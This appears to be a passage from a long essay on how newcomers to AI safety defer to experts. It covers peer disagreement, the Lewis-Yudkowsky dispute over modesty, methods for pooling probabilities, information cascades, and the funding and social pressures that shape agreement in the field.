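For prediction, Ngo rated coherence at 5, because he thought that people with the greatest impact often hold strong and coherent views. He rated calibrated probabilities at only 2. He also found past advice easier to judge. The main effect of Yudkowsky's advice had been to start technical work on alignment much earlier, which both men considered good. Shah was less sure about the overall effect. Several machine learning researchers had told him they associated the subject with "crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and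 Bostrom and others might have drawn people into the field anyway.

The scores are guesses, but they show why Goldman's novice has such difficulty here. The evidence Shah considered most informative is also the hardest to judge. Coherence is little help to a beginner, since Shah pointed out that most reputed experts have coherent views, and that coherent views can contradict one another and still all seem compelling. This leaves stated beliefs, which Garfinkel used as evidence. They are an imperfect guide, but a newcomer can at least examine them.

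A foundation can also divide its resources more easily than a person can. It can spend 30% of its budget on Yudkowsky's priorities, but a student who gave them 30% of a doctorate would be unlikely to finish. Shah responded by considering newcomers as a group. If organisers who had been sending one newcomer in ten to study Yudkowsky's approach doubled the weight they gave it, they would send two in ten. This helps the organisers, but it doesn't help a student work out which approach is right. Ngo thought deference should play a much smaller role in choosing what to work on than in spending money, and was most enthusiastic about people who act on strong worldviews of their own.

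## How opinions can be combined, and how copying distorts the result

Someone who has chosen which researchers to trust must still combine those researchers' opinions with one another and with his or her own. Philosophers have mostly studied the simplest version of this problem, in which two equally capable people consider the same evidence and disagree. Their answers apply only imperfectly to AI safety, where it is hard to tell who is equally capable and many opinions come from the same few sources.

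### Equal weight or the evidence itself

Philosophers call two such people epistemic peers. In a standard example, two friends with equally good eyesight watch the same horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is just as confident that Horse B did. According to the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen defended, each friend should give the other's judgement the same weight as their own, so both should become unsure who won. Neither can fairly insist that they saw the race clearly, because the other can insist on the same thing.

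Thomas Kelly objected that this leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two analysts study the same file, which supports 20% confidence in a claim. One reads it correctly and answers 20%, while the other misreads it and answers 80%. If they give each other equal weight, both move to 50%. The first then has to abandon a correct answer, and the second ends up looking just as reasonable. Kelly thought that the disagreement is evidence and may be a reason to move, but that the file still counts, and it favours the lower figure.

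Defenders of equal weight can answer that the careful analyst can't tell which of them made the mistake, because both feel that they read the file properly. Kelly may be right about what the analysts ought to believe, but his view doesn't help either of them find out who was careless.

AI safety researchers seldom meet the strict definition of a peer. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, doubt that anyone can say clearly when two people share the same evidence. They give the example of two chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones but can't explain how. Both look at the same chick, and one is 70% sure it is male while the other is 90% sure. They may have responded to different features of the bird. Two researchers who have read the same papers can differ in the same way, since each also relies on years of experience that they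 can't fully put into words.

### The 2017 dispute over modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) urged a strong form of the equal weight view on the effective altruism and rationalist communities, two overlapping movements from which AI safety drew many of its researchers. Lewis argued that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any one peer, and should give experts' views more weight than their own.

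Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who have discussed a tree at length. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis saw no reason for their estimates to differ from Oliver's. If they keep their original estimates, Oliver can profit from them. He can buy a ticket from Beatrice for 40p that pays £1 if the tree is an oak, then sell it to Adam for 80p, earning 40p whatever the tree is.

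Lewis argued that Adam's 80% already sums up what he knows about leaf shapes, so moving to 60% doesn't ignore that knowledge. If Adam takes the average and then edges back towards 80% because the leaves still look right to him, he counts the evidence from the leaves twice.

Lewis argued for even more deference to experts. He compared an amateur's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and someone with access to the clock gains nothing by averaging in the sundial. He advised finding the relevant experts and believing them if they agree. If they disagree, he said, one should have little confidence in any answer, however convincing one side's arguments seem.

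Yudkowsky took the opposite position in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in 2017. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, discusses when a person should expect to be able to do something unusually well. One example is a reader whose doctor recommends eating less and exercising, while educated-sounding bloggers promote an odd diet based on flavourless, high-calorie food.

Yudkowsky's best argument is that experts' reliability depends on their incentives, which outsiders can often examine. If a share is obviously too cheap, traders can make money by buying it, which corrects the price. An amateur should therefore trust the market price over their own estimate. But someone who notices a bad rule in a hospital usually earns nothing by correcting it, so the rule may survive even though several doctors know it is bad. A person who sees why nobody has fixed a problem can reasonably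 believe they have found a solution the experts missed. On this view, general maxims about how far to trust experts do more harm than good, and people should judge each case separately. The reviewer who summarised the argument in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agreed with it but found it fairly obvious, and had not encountered the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky was attacking.

Lewis answered such critics well by asking, "How are you better?" Showing that economists are biased does not show that an amateur economist is less biased, and the professionals still know more. He also looked at people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong. His impression was that their bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still fail more often than not, though he did not count their hits and misses. He compared them to venture capitalists, who can do well overall although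 most of their investments fail. Their disagreement is a reason to look at a question again, but not yet to adopt their answer.

He also proposed that anyone who believes they have an argument the experts have overlooked should test it by showing it to the experts. If the argument is as strong as they think, many experts will change their minds. If few do, it was probably weaker than it seemed. The argument's proponent and a sceptic could bet on the result, with the loser paying an expert for the time spent reading.

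Lewis discussed several difficulties with strong modesty. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject views as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently become less modest. He admitted that his solution, to be modest about everything except modesty, was inelegant. A more practical difficulty is deciding who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the Manhattan Project's physicists would have said it could. An outsider would already have needed to understand something about the question to know that the physicists were the right people to ask.

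A newcomer to AI safety faces the same difficulty when choosing among machine learning researchers, safety specialists and superforecasters. Lewis wrote that when experts remain hopelessly divided on a question, nobody else is likely to do better, which he called "a counsel of despair". That is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence about AI risk in either direction, but it doesn't give a newcomer a specific estimate. Yudkowsky's method could give one, but it requires judging where the experts have gone wrong, which newcomers usually can't do.

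Lewis mentioned a compromise that may suit them better, which is to use their own reasoning to divide a question into parts and then defer to specialists on each part. Some astronomers, for example, once dismissed space travel. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it required, but they did not know whether a rocket could produce it. Someone who had separated the two questions would have asked the astronomers how much acceleration was needed and the rocket scientists whether a rocket could produce it.

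If everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything new. Lewis therefore recommended keeping two numbers, one "by my lights" (an independent impression) and one "all things considered". He quoted the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach his own conclusions about economic models but would adopt the consensus policy if he were dictator. Similarly, an AI safety researcher can spend years on an approach they expect to fail, because someone in the field is more likely to succeed if many people each try something different. Lewis conceded that few people may be able to stay motivated like that, and that pioneers may have to be overconfident to do their best work.

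### Three ways to pool probabilities

Oliver's method of averaging is only one way to combine opinions. Two others use odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1 in favour, and 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. For n people whose probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and whose odds are o₁ to oₙ, the three rules are:

- Average the probabilities: pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n
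- Average the log-odds, meaning the logarithms of the odds, and convert back: pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)
- Multiply the odds: pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

Easwaran and colleagues proposed the last rule as a simple substitute for full Bayesian reasoning. In full Bayesian reasoning, a person treats every opinion as evidence and works out how likely each combination of opinions would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They consider this method correct but impractical. Even with four possibilities and two colleagues who round their probabilities to the nearest tenth, a person would need to track more than 300,000 combinations.

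The table shows what the three rules give for two pairs of opinions. The calculations use even prior odds, meaning the claim was as likely to be true as false before anyone looked at the evidence.

| Rule | Opinions of 5% and 90% | Opinions of 80% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 47.5% | 80% |
| Average the log-odds | 41% | 80% |
| Multiply the odds | 32% | 94% |

In the first case the odds are 1/19 and 9. Their product is 9/19, or about 0.47, which corresponds to a probability of 9/28, or 32%. Averaging the log-odds means taking the square root of 0.47, which gives odds of 0.69 and a probability of 41%. Both results are below 47.5% because 5% is further from even odds than 90% is. A probability of 5% means the claim is 19 times as likely to be false as true, while 90% means it is only nine times as likely to be true as false.

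Anyone who quotes an average p(doom) has chosen a rule for combining estimates, and when the probabilities are small, that choice can change the result severalfold. If one researcher puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and another at 10%, the average of the probabilities is about 5%, nearly all of which comes from the more worried researcher. Averaging the log-odds gives about 1%.

The rules differ more fundamentally in the second case, where two people are both 80% confident. Both kinds of averaging leave them at 80%, while multiplying their odds raises them to 94%. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and use an example from Christensen to show that it can be reasonable. A doctor calculates a dose and is 97% sure that it is right. A colleague independently arrives at the same dose and is 96% sure. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident because of the colleague's support,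 which is absurd. Multiplying the odds raises the doctor's confidence to over 99.8%.

Another practical advantage of the rule is that it gives the same result in whatever order opinions arrive. Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% probability, then meets a colleague who gives it 50% and later one who gives it 80%. Averaging after each meeting takes them to 40% and then to 60%. Had they met the colleagues in the opposite order, they would have ended at 52.5%. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in either order.

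But multiplying is right only if the opinions rest on independent evidence, meaning that if you already knew the truth, learning one person's evidence wouldn't help you predict the other's. The two doctors meet this condition if each did the calculation separately. If the second only glanced at the first doctor's working and saw nothing wrong, the true probability is much closer to 97% than to 99.8%. Franz Dietrich showed that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying amounts to adding the other person's evidence to one's own under suitable conditions. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on this result.

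The prior odds matter too. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California who all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. If each of them puts the chance of sun on Saturday at 80%, they have learned nothing from one another and should stay at 80%. To allow for this, each person's odds have to be divided by the shared starting odds, s, before they are multiplied:

pooled odds = s × (o₁/s) × (o₂/s) × … × (oₙ/s)

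For AI risk, this correction can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two researchers with independent evidence both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If both started from 50%, each found evidence that lowered the estimate, and combining their evidence lowers it further, to about 1%. If both started from 1%, each found evidence that raised the estimate, and combining it gives 55%. Researchers disagree about the right starting point, and few who publish an estimate say what theirs was, so multiplying published estimates is unreliable even when they are independent.

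Pooling can also go wrong when an estimate has several steps. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century and a 10% chance that it would then escape control. Another gives 10% and 90%. Both put the overall risk at 9%. But if a newcomer averages their answers to each question separately, both averages are 50% and the overall risk is 25%, almost three times what either researcher believes. This is a numerical version of Ngo's worry about deferring question by question. The better answer is 9% if the newcomer trusts the researchers' overall judgement, and 25% if the newcomer trusts their knowledge of each step.

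### What agreement is worth when opinions share a source

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. Lewis pointed out that if guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of their average is that of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. The average of 100 guesses therefore has a tenth of the typical error of one guess.

If people tend to make the same errors, there is much less cancelling. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. When every pair in a group of n people has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

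n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 20 researchers have a correlation of 0.5, their combined opinion is worth that of 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent researchers. Adding 80 more of the same kind raises the figure only to 1.98, and it can never exceed 2. One outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add far more than those 80, provided that people gave the outsider's opinion enough weight instead of counting it as one vote among many.

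The formula also connects averaging opinions with multiplying their odds. In a simple model where everyone has equally good evidence, errors follow a bell curve and the prior odds are even, the right method is to average the log-odds and multiply the result by the effective number of people. Suppose all 20 researchers say 80%. If they are independent, multiplying their odds makes the claim practically certain. The probability is about 93% if their correlation is 0.5, and stays at 80% if they all copied one person.

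The 0.5 is only an illustration, and a correlation is hard to estimate on questions where nobody has yet found out who was wrong. But it is probably well above zero in AI safety, since so many researchers learned the arguments from the same few people. The modesty dispute includes a small example of two opinions sharing a source. A conversation with Ben Pace partly prompted the blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017), and Lewis also thanks Pace for his comments. The blogger finished the post before noticing that Lewis had published very similar points a few days earlier, so a reader who didn't know about Pace could take it as independent support for Lewis.

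Correlation also arises when people update on one another and then report the updated view as their own. Easwaran and colleagues give an example with three people. One is 80% sure of a claim, and two others, who have independent evidence, are each 60% sure. If the first person multiplies all three odds, they reach 90%, which is correct. But if the other two talk first, each rises from 60% to 69%. If the first person then treats those two opinions as independent, they reach 95%, as if they had heard from four people at 60% instead of two. Lewis recognised that his own advice could cause this double counting, and suggested that people usually publish their independent impression and keep their all-things-considered view to themselves.

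A commenter under the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty* described a simple model of the damage. People guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person's guess is a mixture of their own observation and the average of all earlier guesses:

guess = D × (average so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

D is the amount of deference. In the commenter's unpublished simulations, the crowd approached the true weight more slowly as D increased, because deference gives early observations more weight in the average. With D at 50%, the first person's observation makes up about a quarter of the average after 20 people have guessed, compared with a twentieth if nobody had deferred. The average is then only about as accurate as that of ten independent guesses. Deferring still helps the twentieth person, whose guess has only about half the typical error of their own observation.

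Prominent people can have the same effect as early ones. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. Each person's starting opinion influences the outcome roughly in proportion to how many contacts they have, so the group does best if the best-connected people are also the most reliable. In two laboratory experiments, groups drifted towards the first guesses of their best-connected members. In AI safety, a few authors reach nearly everyone, and their influence on the average opinion is weak evidence of how reliable they are.

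### How a group can copy its way to a wrong answer

People in these averaging models still use some of their own evidence, whereas people in an information cascade stop using it. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Both models show how a group of rational people can settle on a false answer even though their combined evidence points to the true one.

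Imagine a bag that is equally likely to contain mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People come up one at a time, draw a marble in private and put it back. The marble matches the bag's main colour 70% of the time. Each person then announces which colour they think is more common, and everyone later in line hears the announcement. Each person wants only to be right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own marble.

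1. The first person announces the colour they drew, since they have nothing else to go on.
2. The second person knows what the first one drew. If their own marble is the same colour, they announce it. If it is different, the evidence is balanced and they go by their own marble. Either way, their announcement also shows what they drew.
3. If the first two both said "blue", the third person knows of two blue marbles. Even if they draw a red one, blue is ahead by two to one, so they say "blue" whatever they drew.
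4. The fourth person realises that the third would have said "blue" in any case, so they have learned nothing from it. They too know of two blue marbles and say "blue", and so does everyone after them.
5. If the first two disagreed, their marbles cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

Suppose the bag is mostly red. The chance that the first two people both draw red is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both draw blue is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they draw different colors, the process starts again with the next pair. The group settles on the wrong answer in about 15.5% of cases (0.09/(0.49 + 0.09)). A cascade usually starts quickly, because the chance that ten people pass without one is about 1%.

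If 21 people instead reported their own marbles and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 3% of the time. The marbles are no more reliable than before, but the vote counts all of them. Copying was still reasonable for the people in the cascade, because someone who follows it is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who relies on their own marble. However, copying gave the people after them no new information.

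If the first 20 people all say "blue", an outsider who doesn't know about the copying will think each is reporting a marble, and will put the odds in favour of blue at more than 20 million to one. But only the first two announcements carried any information, so the real odds are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to one.

AI safety resembles this model in some ways. Newcomers arrive after others have made their choices, and they can see where people work more easily than they can see why. Taking a job is also all-or-nothing, like announcing a colour, so someone who thinks a research programme is slightly better than the alternatives and someone who is certain of it may both join and then look equally convinced. Lewis complained in 2017 that effective altruists and rationalists were quick to contradict outside experts but treated a few "thought leaders" of their own with something close to "fawning obeisance".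 If that was true, much of the agreement within those communities deserved about as much weight as the later announcements of "blue".

A research community differs from the people in line in other ways. Researchers publish arguments and probabilities, not just a choice between two colours. If everyone in the marble game announced an exact probability, no cascade would form. The first person would put the chance of blue at 70% or 30%, depending on the marble they drew. The second would then raise or lower that figure, and everyone else could work out the second person's draw from the change. Researchers can also change their minds, and new evidence keeps arriving.

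The cascade also depends on every private signal being weak. Zollman explains that if a person has some chance of getting evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements, an endless line of people will eventually reach the truth. Such evidence is more likely for claims that a single clear experiment could refute than for the question of whether AI will take control.

In laboratory versions, groups fail to use all their information, much as the theory predicts, but real people also differ from the rational ones in the model. Some follow their own marble when they should copy, which helps everyone after them. But people also fail to realise that they should ignore the later announcements in a cascade, which makes matters worse. In one experiment, not everyone who received a private signal that should have been strong enough to break the cascade acted on it, which suggests that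 a well-informed dissenter may not always speak up.

Researchers also don't draw their marbles separately, because they get much of their evidence from the same books and published experiments. The comparison with 21 voters is therefore too optimistic. Even if every researcher reported an honest independent impression, a majority would be wrong more than 3% of the time.

### Whether researchers should hear less from one another

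If copying does so much damage, researchers might do better with less contact. Zollman found in 2007 that less contact could help even when people share only evidence, not conclusions. In his model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug they currently prefer, sees how the patients do, and tells their contacts. Everyone then updates correctly on all the results they have heard.

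The new drug is in fact better, but by chance it may do badly at first. If all the doctors hear about the bad results at once, they may all return to the old drug. Nobody then collects more data on the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake. If each doctor talks only to two neighbours in a ring, the bad news travels slowly, and somebody usually keeps prescribing the new drug long enough for better results to come in. In Zollman's simulations, the groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

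*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of values. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%, barely above the old drug's 50%. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right in every simulation, while the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 20 for the connected group.

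Less contact helped noticeably only when the problem was hard, meaning few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options. In a 2016 preprint of the same study, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they concluded more mildly that people should be somewhat less confident that the effect is common in real communities. In his own recent review, Zollman accepts that the effect depends on how difficult the problem is, and adds that reducing contact can polarise a community as well as slow it down. He also cites several experiments in which groups solving difficult search problems sometimes did better with less information about one another.

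AI safety may well be one of the hard cases, since it is a small field with little data on its main questions. But in the model, doctors who try the new drug always learn something about whether it works, so the model fits best where researchers compare techniques they can test today. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data. Some researchers can keep testing an approach after it has fallen out of favour, and the whole group can demand more evidence before abandoning an approach. Both remedies keep the group from giving up too early and still let everyone see all the results.

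### What else is lost when people borrow conclusions

Most of these models measure the harm from deference by how often a group gets the answer wrong. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen listed other harms in *Dangers of deference* (2022). He accepted that deferring often makes sense, because other people know more about many things and specialising is useful. But he thought that borrowed opinions tend to stop working as beliefs a person can plan with and correct.

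His first point is that a borrowed conclusion comes without the reasons behind it. Suppose a student believes that AI will match humans at nearly all tasks by 2035 because a respected forecaster said so. Then a shortage of computer chips halves the growth of computing power. If the forecaster's argument depended on that growth, the date should be years later, but if it depended on better algorithms, the date might hardly change. The student can't tell which, and has to wait for the forecaster to publish a new date. The student will also find it hard to use the forecast to choose a project, since a project that is useful if computing power grows rapidly may be useless if progress comes from new ideas.

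Benson-Tilsen also thought that deference weakens people's motivation. It is discouraging to work on a plan without seeing for oneself why it is good. Someone who intends to defer anyway has little reason to look for new information, so the group gets less of it. If many people defer to the same few, they will make the same mistakes and leave the same possibilities unexplored.

Other dangers on his list come from guessing a respected person's beliefs from their actions, which are a poor guide. A senior researcher might join an AI company because they hope to restrain it, and a newcomer might conclude that the researcher considers its plans safe. A public figure may also say something for appearances, and their admirers may come to sincerely believe it even though the figure never did. Some people only copy the way a respected person talks, without adopting a belief.

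Benson-Tilsen thought that funding based on borrowed opinions leaves room for hype, fraud and people who want power, because the funders aren't checking the reasons themselves. He thought all these effects grow stronger when people defer to whoever already receives the most deference. He gave no data for these claims, and some are easier to believe than others. The loss of reasons hardly needs data, because borrowing a conclusion means taking it without the reasons behind it. Somebody could test whether deference makes people less curious.

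He advised people to track whether they are believing what someone told them, guessing at what someone thinks, or only imitating a stance, and to give substantial weight in their decisions to what they can see for themselves. He did not recommend ignoring other people's arguments. One commenter suggested that researchers who want to make discoveries should defer mainly about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust holds a surprising view, the commenter said, they should make a note to study what that person studied, and use their own judgement throughout. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and added that one can learn another person's theory in detail without deciding whether it is true.

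Another commenter thought the list undervalued deference, which saves a lot of time and probably makes people right more often, at least if they defer to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Deferring to the mainstream is sound advice in medicine or engineering, but a newcomer to AI safety first has to decide who counts as mainstream.

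## Who is deferred to, and the social pressures behind it

The most direct evidence of whom people in AI safety already trust is an October 2022 survey about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, such as matching humans at nearly all tasks. Sam Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, analysed replies from 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong.

### Whom forum users trusted on timelines

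In the survey reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), respondents named, in order, the three sources they deferred to most. They could name themselves if they relied on their own inside view or independent impression. "Myself" and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, each named about twice as often as anyone further down, or more. Cotra must therefore have been named roughly four times as often as anyone outside these top six answers. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the groups stayed the same.

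People's sources were less varied than the list of names suggests. Clarke thought that some of the forecasters had highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so he also counted the answers by group. He put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy cluster, along with Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called "Bioanchors". Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, made up another cluster, and Kokotajlo had one to himself. Someone who deferred to Cotra, Bioanchors and Karnofsky was relying on roughly one school of thought. If the errors of three sources have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only 1.5 independent sources under the formula for correlated opinions.

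The respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble other forum users, let alone the people who make decisions based on timelines. The survey also didn't ask how much weight they gave each source, so someone who followed Cotra almost completely and someone who slightly preferred her to two others would have given the same answer. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones, in which case the survey missed part of the deference.

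The large number of people who answered "myself" is especially hard to interpret. Respondents had to decide for themselves how closely they must examine an argument before its conclusion counted as their own. Clarke added that people with inside views may have been keener to respond "because it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter thought that anonymity wouldn't remove this bias, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own, and suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?"

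*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to set other people's opinions aside and answer from their own model of the world as far as possible. That instruction helps only if people remember which of their beliefs they took from others.

Few respondents relied on surveys of AI researchers or on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Clarke approved. He saw little reason to expect AI researchers to be good at forecasting, which isn't their job, and many had given inconsistent answers in earlier surveys. But another commenter pointed out that the research group Epoch had given more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, and it can't show whom people trust in 2026, since it long predates work such as Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*.

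### Pressure to have a view and pressure to share one

Neel Nanda, now a research scientist at Google, has described the pressure he felt to form an inside view when he was entering the field. People told him to do this rather than work on a problem just because cleverer people cared about it. He thought this meant that, before he graduated, he had to work out for himself whether AI was a real danger and which research would reduce it most. That seemed impossible, because experts who had thought about these questions for years disagreed with one another. He also felt that relying on their judgement was low-status. He could have taken a safe job in quantitative finance, which he knew he would enjoy, and he almost gave up on AI safety.

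Nanda stayed after three internships in a year showed him that he could try the work and still return to finance. He also spoke to an OpenAI researcher who said he had started without clear views and formed them on the job. Nanda describes himself as an anxious person who copes badly with uncertainty, so others may have taken the same advice more calmly. But at least one reader, who organised a local group, recognised the experience. This reader had felt like an impostor for lacking inside views, and also put some of that down to anxiety.

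Owen Cotton-Barratt described a pressure on junior people to adopt a senior person's view and present it as their own. Senior people may be pleased when others independently reach views like theirs, because the agreement looks like a sign of good judgement. This pressure is hard to detect because the senior person often does know more, so a junior person whose real motive is acceptance can sincerely explain the agreement as respect for expertise.

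Cotton-Barratt also thought that leaders sometimes press for shared beliefs because they are reluctant to give orders. Effective altruists admire people who think for themselves and act on their conscience, so asking someone to follow a plan they doubt can seem wrong. A leader who won't ask for obedience may instead use social pressure to make everyone believe in the plan. Cotton-Barratt considered this worse for coordination than asking for obedience, and more harmful to people's thinking. If people must believe in the plan to belong, those who doubt it have to keep quiet or talk themselves out of the doubt.

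A junior researcher can satisfy both pressures by adopting a senior researcher's view, learning the arguments for it and calling it an inside view. This need not be dishonest, since people normally acquire inside views by studying other people's arguments. However, if a different supervisor would have convinced the junior researcher just as easily, their agreement is weak evidence of which supervisor is right. Some of the people who answered "myself" in Clarke's survey may have learned their view from Cotra's forecast.

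Effective altruists have argued about whether they defer unusually often. In *Deference Culture in EA*, the forum user Joey (2022) complained that they did. In his experience, even highly involved members often deferred about which cause to support or which career to choose without looking into the question. Kokotajlo replied that the graduate students and law students he had known probably deferred just as much, but that effective altruists were much more likely to say so. Another commenter answered that the movement still deferred a lot by the standards it claimed to follow.

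Kokotajlo agreed with that, and said deference had especially frustrated him on AI timelines, a topic he knew a lot about. A few months later, Clarke's respondents named him as one of the people they deferred to most. Stefan Schubert, another commenter, thought instead that many effective altruists defer too little, because people generally give their own beliefs too much weight. None of them had measured how much anyone deferred. But if Kokotajlo was right about the labelling, the damage would be smaller, since a reader who knows that an opinion came from someone else can avoid counting it twice.

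### How entry, money and jobs can produce agreement

Institutions can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind, by influencing who enters a field and who stays. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied this in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (First Monday, 2024). They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforce one another. For example, a student might join a reading group, take career advice from people who share its concerns, and work at a technology company while following safety research on the same forums.

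*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), by Ahmed and her co-authors, found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and saw a risk of epistemic monoculture, in which everyone reasons from the same assumptions. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, Ahmed gave examples of people who had come to the community for reasons other than belief. Some computer science professors wanted to be freed from teaching and had accepted grants from the FTX Future Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, without asking what ideas lay behind the money. She had also met people in effective altruism merchandise who told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas.

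Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue about power in AI. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), one of the editors explained that the issue brought together work that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. The other editor believed that computing researchers discourage criticism of their own community. That may be true, but reviewers who were fellow contributors probably sympathised with the paper. It is more useful for showing how ideas reach newcomers than for judging how many newcomers would have accepted them anyway.

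Mentoring programmes are one way into AI safety research. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends two, MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants, even a mild preference for like-minded people would make a large difference. If 1,000 people apply, half of whom share the mentors' outlook, and the mentors accept 6% of that half and 3% of the rest, the programme admits 30 people who agree with the mentors and 15 who don't. An observer might take this two-thirds majority as a sign that the outlook is convincing, even though it was produced by selection before the programme began.

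The 6% and 3% figures are invented, and Transformer offers no evidence that MATS mentors prefer people who agree with them. Mentors do have an innocent reason to prefer such people, because an applicant who believes in a project is more likely to work hard on it. Familiarity can matter too. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

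Much of the field's money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". Transformer reports that figure but gives no total for the whole field, so Coefficient's share is unclear. *Math for AI safety* lists other funders researchers can apply to, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute.

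Karnofsky and Cotra, two of the forecasters people trusted most in Clarke's survey, worked for Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders. This concentration matters because anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to take their timelines seriously. But Cotra had also published one of the most detailed forecasts available, and people may have found it convincing. Clarke didn't ask respondents why they trusted a source, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

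Researchers have made a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI system's internal calculations produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked about the incentives in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Hendrycks may be right, but many researchers could also have chosen the subject because it lets them run experiments and get visible results. Not everyone has followed the trend, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work in the area.

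Researchers who join AI companies face other pressures. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers believe they need to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. Friendships and careers also span the companies and the organisations that check their work. At METR, a nonprofit that tests the companies' models, a founder and several researchers came from those companies, and some staff used to work for Coefficient Giving and other groups linked to effective altruism. Transformer's sources generally thought people handle these conflicts in good faith. Even so, someone who criticises a company's plans may be criticising a friend or a possible future employer.

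Employees often own shares too, which gives them a reason to think well of their company and something to lose if they speak out. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. They asked companies to promise not to punish criticism about risk "by hindering any vested economic benefit", meaning shares or other pay that an employee has already earned. The letter doesn't show how many employees changed what they said or believed as a result, and some, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, have published alarming estimates while still in their jobs.

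Companies can also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said this influenced which projects people took on, since few wanted to spend months on work they might never publish. A former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These are the recollections of former staff at one company. If they are typical, a company's publications are not enough to show that its researchers agree.

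### What forums reward

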